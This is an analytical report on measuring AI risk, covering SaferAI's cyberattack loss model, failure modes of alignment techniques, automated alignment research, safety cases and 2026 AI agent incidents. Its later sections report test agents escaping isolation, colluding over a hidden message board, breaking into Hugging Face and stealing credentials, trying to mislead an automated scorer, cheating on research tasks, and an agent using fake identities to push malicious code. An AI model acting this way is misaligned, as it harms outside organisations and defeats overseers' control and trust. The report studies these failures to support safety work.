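Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's distributions and calculated the yearly loss. It did this many times (100,000 in the ransomware scenario's published results) to show how widely the possible losses vary.

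Those results use estimates from a large language model, which the researchers also used in place of human experts. The table shows the most likely values for the inputs that AI might change most.

| Input or result | Without AI | With late-2025 AI | With AI that solves all the selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Get into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
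| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | $103 million | $196 million |
| 90% range for the loss | not calculated this way | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The first two totals were calculated differently, so the $1 million difference between them doesn't measure how much AI added. The $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely inputs, while the other totals are the peaks of lopsided distributions with a few very large losses. The ranges are more informative. For late-2025 AI, the top is about 200 times the bottom.

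### Human experts and a language model

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of difficulty. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. Estimating this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's LessWrong post about the project.

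For the other eight scenarios, the researchers took estimates only from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model, which they told to answer as five different security specialists. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where they had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and by 15% at most. But its estimates for quantities such as the number of gangs were often lower, by up to 70%.

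Small gaps like these can become large when the inputs are multiplied. If the language model's figures for gangs and attempts were both 70% below the human experts', the expected loss would be 91% lower. For the scenario as a whole, the human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the language model's estimates implied, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The language model also sometimes estimated that an AI system would help attackers less if it could solve harder tasks, although the question assumed that it could solve all the easier ones too. The human answers also had flaws. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the value without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The five simulated specialists agreed with each other more than the humans did, but they were all the same language model,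 so their agreement is not good evidence that they were right.

### Results across the nine scenarios

Late-2025 AI increased the expected loss in most scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing, where it can write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The expected loss fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. One explanation, taken from the language model's output, is that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also found that the language model's ranges were often narrower than those in the estimates without AI, and narrower ranges can lower an average by themselves.

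For quantities such as the number of gangs, the researchers calculated the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the limits are 1 and 40, which gives a mean of 13.5. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the limits to 8 and 14, the mean falls to 10.3. The expected loss drops by almost a quarter, even though AI hasn't deterred any gangs. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes skilled attackers less dangerous.

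The paired scenarios gave mixed results for larger targets. In the ransomware scenarios, more gangs attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the infrastructure scenarios, more attackers turned to large targets as AI improved, but successful attacks on them grew less than those on small ones.

The researchers also calculated how much each input contributed to the change. Because the model multiplies the inputs, the researchers compared the logarithms of the changes. If AI quadrupled the number of gangs attacking and doubled their chance of success, the number of gangs would account for two thirds of the increase, since log 4 is twice log 2. No single input dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The attack steps that mattered most were getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights,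 moving to other machines and doing the final damage, but their order of importance varied.

In the human estimates for the ransomware scenario, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle to the gang than moving to other machines when it had no AI. With late-2025 AI, moving to other machines was the bigger obstacle. A small company could use such a result to decide which step to defend, but the estimates depend on the judgment of nine people.

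### What has changed since 2025

The researchers wanted benchmarks that existing AI systems were still far from mastering. To represent "current" AI, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, where it solved about half the tasks, and the o3 agent on BountyBench. Both are well behind the systems of late 2026, when OpenAI rates its Astra models as Critical for cybersecurity, so the estimates for late-2025 AI are out of date. The estimates for AI that solves all the selected tasks may be a better guide to the present, but the calculation can't distinguish a system that only just solves the hardest task from a much stronger one.

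*Quantitative AI risk assessment* still uses the late-2025 estimates. In replies to comments there, a project member said its main limitation was probably its reliance on two benchmarks. The team had not yet compared the estimates with real incident data, but it is working on adding evidence from simulated networks, records of AI use and incident trackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an AI industry body, recommends updating cyber threat models regularly because attackers' methods and the balance between attack and defence keep changing.

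### Whether to divide the question

One commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that the detailed calculation was better than describing a new AI system to experts and asking them to estimate the yearly damage. Experts could allow for effects that the calculation ignores. For example, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, victims will then spend more on defence, and governments may step in. The calculation treats its inputs as independent and keeps defences the same however good AI becomes.

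The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people answering a broad question may be imagining different attacks. It cited older research that favoured dividing such questions, but admitted that recombining the answers could lose the benefit. The commenter objected that experts might agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total. The real dispute would then be about how to combine the answers, and the organisers would have settled it themselves by choosing the formula.

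That objection is convincing about the total. But the detailed version shows whether experts disagree about the number of gangs or the cost of recovery, which a single figure from each expert wouldn't. The team hopes to try both approaches and use the broad estimates to correct the detailed ones, which seems the best way to settle the question.

### What the numbers can and cannot rank

SaferAI warns against using its figures directly for decisions, though it thinks they can help with relative comparisons, such as setting priorities. Even these comparisons need care. Phishing had the largest proportional increase, but that may not be the largest increase in dollars, since doubling a $10 million loss adds less than raising a $1 billion loss by 5%. The estimates for eight of the nine scenarios also come only from a language model, which gave much lower totals than humans in the ninth. The order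 of those eight would stay the same if the model underestimated them all equally, but nobody has tested whether it does.

The nine losses can't simply be added, either. The access broker in scenario 3 sells passwords that other criminals use for ransomware, so part of the scenario's loss may be counted again in another scenario.

Someone choosing a safety method can best use the calculation to trace the method's effect on expected loss. Halving the chance that any one essential step succeeds halves the expected loss, if nothing else changes. Safeguards on the AI system itself are harder to include because SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to the system's abilities. The researchers suggest adding the probability of getting that access as another input. This input would affect only the harm that AI adds. For example, if AI raises a yearly loss from $100 million to $200 million,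 a safeguard that denies AI to half of the gangs, all otherwise similar, saves only about $50 million a year, because those gangs can still attack without AI.

The results also don't cover attacks that SaferAI filtered out or never considered. One scenario outside the nine is a worm, malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the powerful exploits that a worm needs, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars per year. The estimate shows that the most costly scenario could be missing from the nine, but it depends on too large an assumption to show that worms are the greater danger.

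### Why misalignment is harder to model

Ransomware is unusually well suited to this kind of calculation. Police have counted the members of criminal groups, analysts track ransom payments, and companies answer surveys about their losses. The attackers mostly want money, and the harm is easy to express in dollars. But SaferAI had to guess how many gangs there were and how often their attacks failed, because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and victims may not notice them.

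A similar calculation for misalignment would need the number of AI systems with harmful aims, how often they would act on those aims, and their chance of getting past each safeguard. No equivalent of the ransomware records exists for estimating these. There is also no obvious way to put a monetary value on the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control.

SaferAI's method also has a problem with harms that don't exist without AI. It estimates the loss before AI and then how much AI changes it, but for misalignment the starting figure is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. The researchers met the same problem within cybersecurity. If no amateur has ever attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, they have no past attacks to scale up and would have to choose a number without a baseline. SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear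 risks. For loss of control, the team says it is taking a very different approach that is "more qualitative in nature".

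## Testing safety methods on a chosen set of failures

SaferAI estimated the harm from each kind of attack before considering what would reduce it. Most researchers who evaluate safety methods skip that step and simply choose some failures, then test how well one or more methods handle them. The choice of failures can determine which method looks best and whether a combination of methods looks safe.

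### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. An alignment technique is a way of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. They analysed seven techniques using arguments and published results, without new experiments. The seven are well-known examples from four influential lines of research:

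- Learning from feedback: in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In RLAIF, another AI system gives the ratings, following written principles.
- Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise systems more capable than themselves: in debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that it will outperform its teacher. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the combined result.
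- Interpretability: representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then changes them.
- Safety by design: Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

All of these methods work through a system's training or design. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently.

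They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. This is narrower than a failure scenario, which also describes how the harm comes about. They chose seven failure modes by analysing the techniques' weaknesses, drawing on the literature.

| Failure mode | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High cost | Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety, such as weaker performance |
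| Extreme or sudden ability | AI systems become far more capable, or improve in unexpected jumps |
| Early deception | Systems learn early in their development to pretend that they share human goals |
| Collusion | AI systems cooperate to undermine the supervision of one by another |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly |
| Hard evaluation | Judging a result is not much easier than producing it |
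| Dangerous generalisation | Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations |

Dung and Mai listed failure modes that could affect many techniques and left out those specific to one. For example, debate fails if it is no easier to persuade a judge of a truth than of a falsehood, but their list omits this. Because they chose failure modes this way, the list was bound to include some that techniques share. It also omits ordinary misuse, such as a criminal getting help from a model that has no harmful aims of its own.

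This is their assessment of which techniques are vulnerable to which failure modes:

| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Extreme or sudden ability | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Early deception | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
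| Collusion | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Emergent misalignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Hard evaluation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dangerous generalisation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Some entries in the table conflict with Dung and Mai's text. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would give it four weaknesses instead of two. They also call extreme ability a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear". They describe the whole analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain, so a difference of one or two entries should carry little weight.

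### RLHF and Scientist AI

RLHF does well on cost because companies already use it to make their models more helpful. It is also safe from collusion between AI systems because people provide the feedback. But people can't reliably reward true statements once they can't tell which ones are true, so RLHF is vulnerable to extreme ability and to hard evaluation. A deceptive model could behave well while people are rating it and change its behaviour later. Even a model that isn't deceptive might learn to be honest only in situations like those in training. Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, so RLHF evidently doesn't prevent it.

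Scientist AI has nearly the opposite pattern. Dung and Mai argue that a system needs goals of its own to be deceptively aligned, so a system without them should avoid that failure. Scientist AI also would not depend on people judging its results or on good behaviour carrying over from alignment training. They see no particular reason to expect emergent misalignment in a system trained so differently. Its main weakness is that, for the foreseeable future, it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have strong reasons to use those instead. Dung and Mai also doubt that a lack of goals would be enough for safety in a superintelligent chatbot, because it might manipulate people into giving it more tools, or people might misuse it.

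The choice of failure modes can change which of these two techniques looks better. RLHF passes both tests if a researcher checks only for cost and collusion, while Scientist AI fails on cost and is uncertain on collusion. If the researcher checks only for early deception and dangerous generalisation, Scientist AI passes both and RLHF fails both. Counting the entries in the full table doesn't solve this problem, since it gives every failure mode the same weight. If Scientist AI costs so much that no company will ever build it, its "yes" for high cost matters more than all of its "no" entries.

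People also have more experience with RLHF than with Scientist AI. Companies have used RLHF for years, so researchers know many of its faults. Scientist AI is still a proposal, and Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art system trained with iterated amplification, the other technique they find promising on paper. Scientist AI and iterated amplification may have weaknesses that nobody has had a chance to find.

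### When methods fail together

Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven techniques, all except Scientist AI. Extreme or sudden ability, early deception, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation each affect four techniques, collusion affects three and high cost affects two. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and easy to combine, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer who uses all three may therefore have much less protection than the number of methods suggests.

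Combining safety methods is a common strategy called defence in depth. Dung and Mai illustrate its appeal with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

Even a small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit. In an invented example, three methods each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is

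0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that one condition, with a probability of 5%, defeats all three, and that they are otherwise independent. Each method must then fail in about 5.3% of the remaining cases to keep its overall rate at 10%. The probability that all three fail becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053³) ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times the earlier figure, although no single method has become less reliable. Testing each method alone would not reveal the difference.

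A scenario that defeats every safety method can matter more than a more frequent one. Suppose one condition occurs in 5% of cases and defeats all three methods, while another occurs in 20% of cases but defeats only one, and the other two still fail independently 10% of the time. The more frequent condition then leads to all three methods failing in 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%, of cases. If each joint failure is equally harmful, the rarer condition causes 25 times as much harm.

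The same reasoning applies to choosing a fourth method. A method that fails only under the shared condition fails just 5% of the time, but adding it leaves the joint failure rate at 5%. A method that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons reduces the joint rate to 1.5%. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

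A "yes" in their table means only that a technique might fail under a condition, not how often, which is much weaker than the assumption in this example. If each method instead had an independent 50% chance of failing under the 5% condition, and still failed 10% of the time overall, all three would fail together in about 0.7% of cases. The same three entries could therefore correspond to a joint failure rate of 0.7% or 5%. Dung and Mai do cite one experiment that points to a real shared weakness. RLHF, training on good examples and adversarial training together did not always remove a backdoor in that experiment.

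They also propose combining debate with representation engineering, because only one condition in their table, dangerous generalisation, affects both. But checking one condition at a time can miss combinations. Debate is vulnerable to collusion and representation engineering to early deception, so deceptive systems that also collude might defeat both. This combination is plausible because deceptive systems would have a reason to help each other. High cost also differs from the other conditions, because adding a cheap technique doesn't make an expensive one affordable.

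### Ten failures with public benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested safety methods in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to train a particular failure out of a small model, and ran the training. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

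The researchers chose ten failures that were widely studied and that a model in public use could plausibly exhibit. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap to a perfect score that the winning method closed.

| Target failure | What the tests penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
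| Prompt injection | Following an instruction hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what the model writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
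| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, the agents tried to improve the score on three to five benchmarks. The gap closed on one benchmark is

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

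A model that goes from 40% to 70% has therefore closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using the geometric mean, which favors methods that improve all of them. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, its combined score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets a combined score of zero.

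They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but this check could only detect large losses. An appendix to the revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic's summary therefore overstates the result when it describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". The revised paper says only that capabilities were "largely" preserved.

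### What the researchers held out

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method that scored best on the visible ones beat the untrained model. They also tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. The methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

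These results are good evidence that the agents had done more than fit the visible benchmarks. The researchers also found that optimising for a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalised, so the choice of failure cases mattered even when testing against a single type of failure.

But each hidden test had to involve the same mechanism as the visible tests, in a different setting. For deception, the agents worked on models that lie under pressure, and the hidden benchmark gave the model a new incentive to deceive. The researchers excluded lying on instruction because it is a different mechanism. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of unseen games from a collection the agents were already using. Petri's conversations also targeted the same mechanism. The tests can therefore show that a fix for lying under pressure works in new situations, but they provide little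 evidence about other kinds of deception.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each participant had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers paid participants $150 per hour for up to eight hours to develop an idea. The AI agents cost roughly $4 per hour each.

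The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the best AI method. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

How much better the AI methods did than the human ideas depends on which methods are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the best AI methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. But the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human idea. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero, so any valid AI method that scored above zero would beat them. Because the score is a geometric mean, an idea can score zero by failing on one benchmark even if it worked well on two others.

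The researchers don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is, since some attempts score well by luck. The researchers identified 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues see the results as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, AI agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

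### Why ten successes don't show coverage

Under that arrangement, people still decide which failures matter. Chen and colleagues did not claim that their ten failures were the most likely or most harmful, and they did not estimate how likely or harmful each one was. Their list includes none of OpenAI's three tracked categories, although a jailbreak can be a step towards misusing a model's biological or cyber abilities.

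Their rules also favoured failures that are common and easy to observe. They used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%, to leave room for improvement, and if it had at least 25 independently graded samples. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude rare catastrophic failures, because a model that behaves badly once in 100,000 conversations would score far above 90% on an ordinary benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models to justify one. Others might appear only when an agent works for days, whereas training in these experiments lasted half an hour.

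The gap closed is also different from the share of harm a method removes, which is what determines the method's value. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 30% of attempts and training reduces this to 10%, closing two thirds of the gap. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts still succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Before the training, this attacker's probability of success was over 99%, so the method has prevented only about one in eight of the attacker's successes. For hallucination, where a user might ask each question once, the same improvement would remove two thirds of the errors.

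Fixing one failure may also worsen another. In the main experiment, each method targeted one failure in one model, and the researchers rejected a method only if it damaged general abilities. A method that reduced sycophancy but increased deception could have passed. In a later test that addressed this problem, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. Chen and colleagues warn that this result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. The released model's training presumably also dealt with problems outside the ten, which this comparison didn't measure.

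The revised title describes the result better because it replaces "Alignment Failures" with "Well-characterized Alignment Failures" and drops "Reliably". In an earlier study, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. AI agents may be less dependable at designing evaluations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Deciding which failures to test seems hard to supervise, because no benchmark score would show that an important failure was missing.

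### Justifying the choice in a safety case

A developer can also be required to defend its choice of scenarios as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might write one for cyberattack risks. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

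Their template is for an inability argument, which claims that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. The developer breaks this claim into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that require similar skills, such as hacking puzzles, and checks that the model doesn't raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

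At each stage, the developer also has to explain why the selection is adequate. For scenarios, the evidence could be risk modelling by a respected outside organisation, or an outside review of the developer's own work. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly, because low scores support the developer's inability argument.

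The template deals separately with attacks unlike any already known. Developers can't list these in advance, so Goemans and colleagues propose that they watch for new attacks after release, update the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. This is a practical way to handle what Kaplan and Garrick called the "other" category. But harm could occur before anyone responds, a company may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model, and nobody can effectively recall a model whose weights are public.

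### Whether easy scenarios can stand in for hard ones

Testing every scenario would be impractical, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern in other scenarios.

It is reasonable to infer that a model that fails at an easy attack will also fail at a harder one when the harder attack requires everything the easier one does. A model that can't recognise an obvious flaw in a short program will probably not find a subtle flaw in an operating system. But AI abilities don't always develop in the order people expect. For example, the o3 agent in SaferAI's data failed most of the easiest tasks but solved three much harder ones. A developer who had tested only the easy tasks could have concluded that the agent couldn't solve the harder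 ones.

The attacker's skill matters too. A beginner may not notice when a model's advice is wrong, while an expert can discard nine bad suggestions and use the tenth. The model might therefore fail to help the beginner with a simple attack but save the expert weeks of work on a difficult one. Different attacks also require different abilities. Phishing depends on persuasive writing and finding software flaws depends on understanding code, so there may be no single easiest scenario that represents both kinds of attack.

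The argument is best used to save effort after a broad search for scenarios, which Goemans and colleagues also require. It can show that harder scenarios are less likely, but can't rule them out. It also assumes that the model is trying to do well in tests. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that leading models could deliberately underperform, but OpenAI's evaluators now have to consider that possibility.

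Developers of the most capable models can mostly no longer argue that their models are unable to carry out cyberattacks, since OpenAI rates its Astra models as Critical in that area. They then have to argue that their safeguards are good enough, which calls for different test scenarios. A filter that stops a beginner may not stop a well-funded state, so a developer would learn most by testing against the strongest attackers it needs to stop.

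### Safety cases in 2026

More recent work has not settled how to select scenarios. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the main claim was very broad, but that the safety case seemed to cover only severe harm from misalignment. The reviewers also considered the three risk categories in DeepMind's wider safety framework (misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment) incomplete. They recommend that anyone reviewing a safety case first establish which part of the "risk universe" it covers and how it fits with other safety cases.

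The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. The purpose affects how complete the set of scenarios needs to be. A research paper can examine one danger in detail, but a company that uses the same argument to justify a release also needs to account for the dangers the argument leaves out.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI safety cases with established safety engineering, where everything that follows depends on identifying hazards. It concludes that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify. It also raises the question of who should decide which types of hazard to include, particularly if a regulator will evaluate the safety case.

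Goemans and colleagues left much the same problem open two years earlier, when they asked, "Have we identified all relevant risk models?" Outside reviewers can catch a careless or self-serving selection of scenarios, but they need some standard for what a good selection contains. If two developers submit safety cases based on different scenarios, a regulator could find both arguments sound and still not know which model is safer.

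## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about likelihood

Surveys and numerical models of AI risk relied on judgment because there were hardly any recorded cases of AI systems causing serious trouble on their own. In 2026, developers and a British government institute reported that AI agents had broken into real organisations or tried to deceive real people, though nobody had intended them to. These incidents show that some failure scenarios are possible, but it is much harder to estimate from them how likely those scenarios are.

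### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone, without access to the internet.

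Some agents reached the internet anyway and found a way to exchange messages. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts at other companies without permission. The known damage is far below the minimum for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

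Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

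If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of them. But those 700 did not decide independently. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. The attack was more like one event that spread than 700 separate failures, so the percentage is very little evidence of how often agents misbehave.

### Cause and motive

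OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the attack: the agents cheated to get better scores, kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents.

There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered, since 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI's own timeline gives less support to the description "rare". Agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, and later that month an internal team saw some of the messages and some unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity caused an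 outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents rebuilt their message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Early accounts also gave a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the required answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI describes this too, so the two reports differ more in emphasis than in facts.

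An agent's motive affects which safety method would help. Hiding the answers better might stop an agent that wants to copy them, but it would do little to stop one that already has the answer and wants to mislead the grader.

The outside investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the period, agreed the questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records. They disclosed these limits, but they did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those two questions matter most for p and s, the probability and severity in expected harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for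 a fuller investigation that would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which METR said could take weeks or months.

### What earlier scenarios had foreseen

Researchers had predicted many of the ingredients:

| Feature of the incident | Earlier account | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat to get a better score | Specification gaming, in DeepMind's 2022 review | Closely |
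| Agents attack for days without human direction | Long-range autonomy, one of OpenAI's research categories in 2025 | Closely |
| Agents try to tamper with records of their actions | Undermining safeguards, another of those categories | Mostly, though they aimed to fool the automated scorer |
| Many systems interact in ways that people can't easily stop | One of two paths to catastrophe in DeepMind's review | Partly, since OpenAI did stop them |
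| A system hides long-term aims until people have lost control | Ajeya Cotra's story of Alex | Investigators reported no such plan |

Cheating was well documented by then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. OpenAI had also warned in its framework that a model skilled at hacking might get around monitoring, but it had set no thresholds for long-range autonomy or undermining safeguards.

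Other features of the incident fit the published scenarios poorly. SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios all have human attackers, while OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents had different tasks, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The harm also came from a test meant to make a model safer rather than from a released product. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

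It is easy to match an incident to a listed risk after the event, because the MIT AI Risk Repository is so large that some of its risks would resemble almost any incident. A ranking predicted the attack only if it gave this kind of scenario a higher probability than others beforehand. One cyberattack hardly tests the Delphi panel's ranking, because the category it put at the top, dangerous capabilities, is so broad.

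### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures closer to an incident rate in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

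The share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action is

10 / 122 ≈ 8.2%

Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 15.6%, but would count some runs more than once. The share also varied greatly between models, as AISI's figures imply:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

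The 8.2% figure depends on how often AISI ran each model. If the runs were independent, the uncertainty range would be roughly 4% to 15%. But one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

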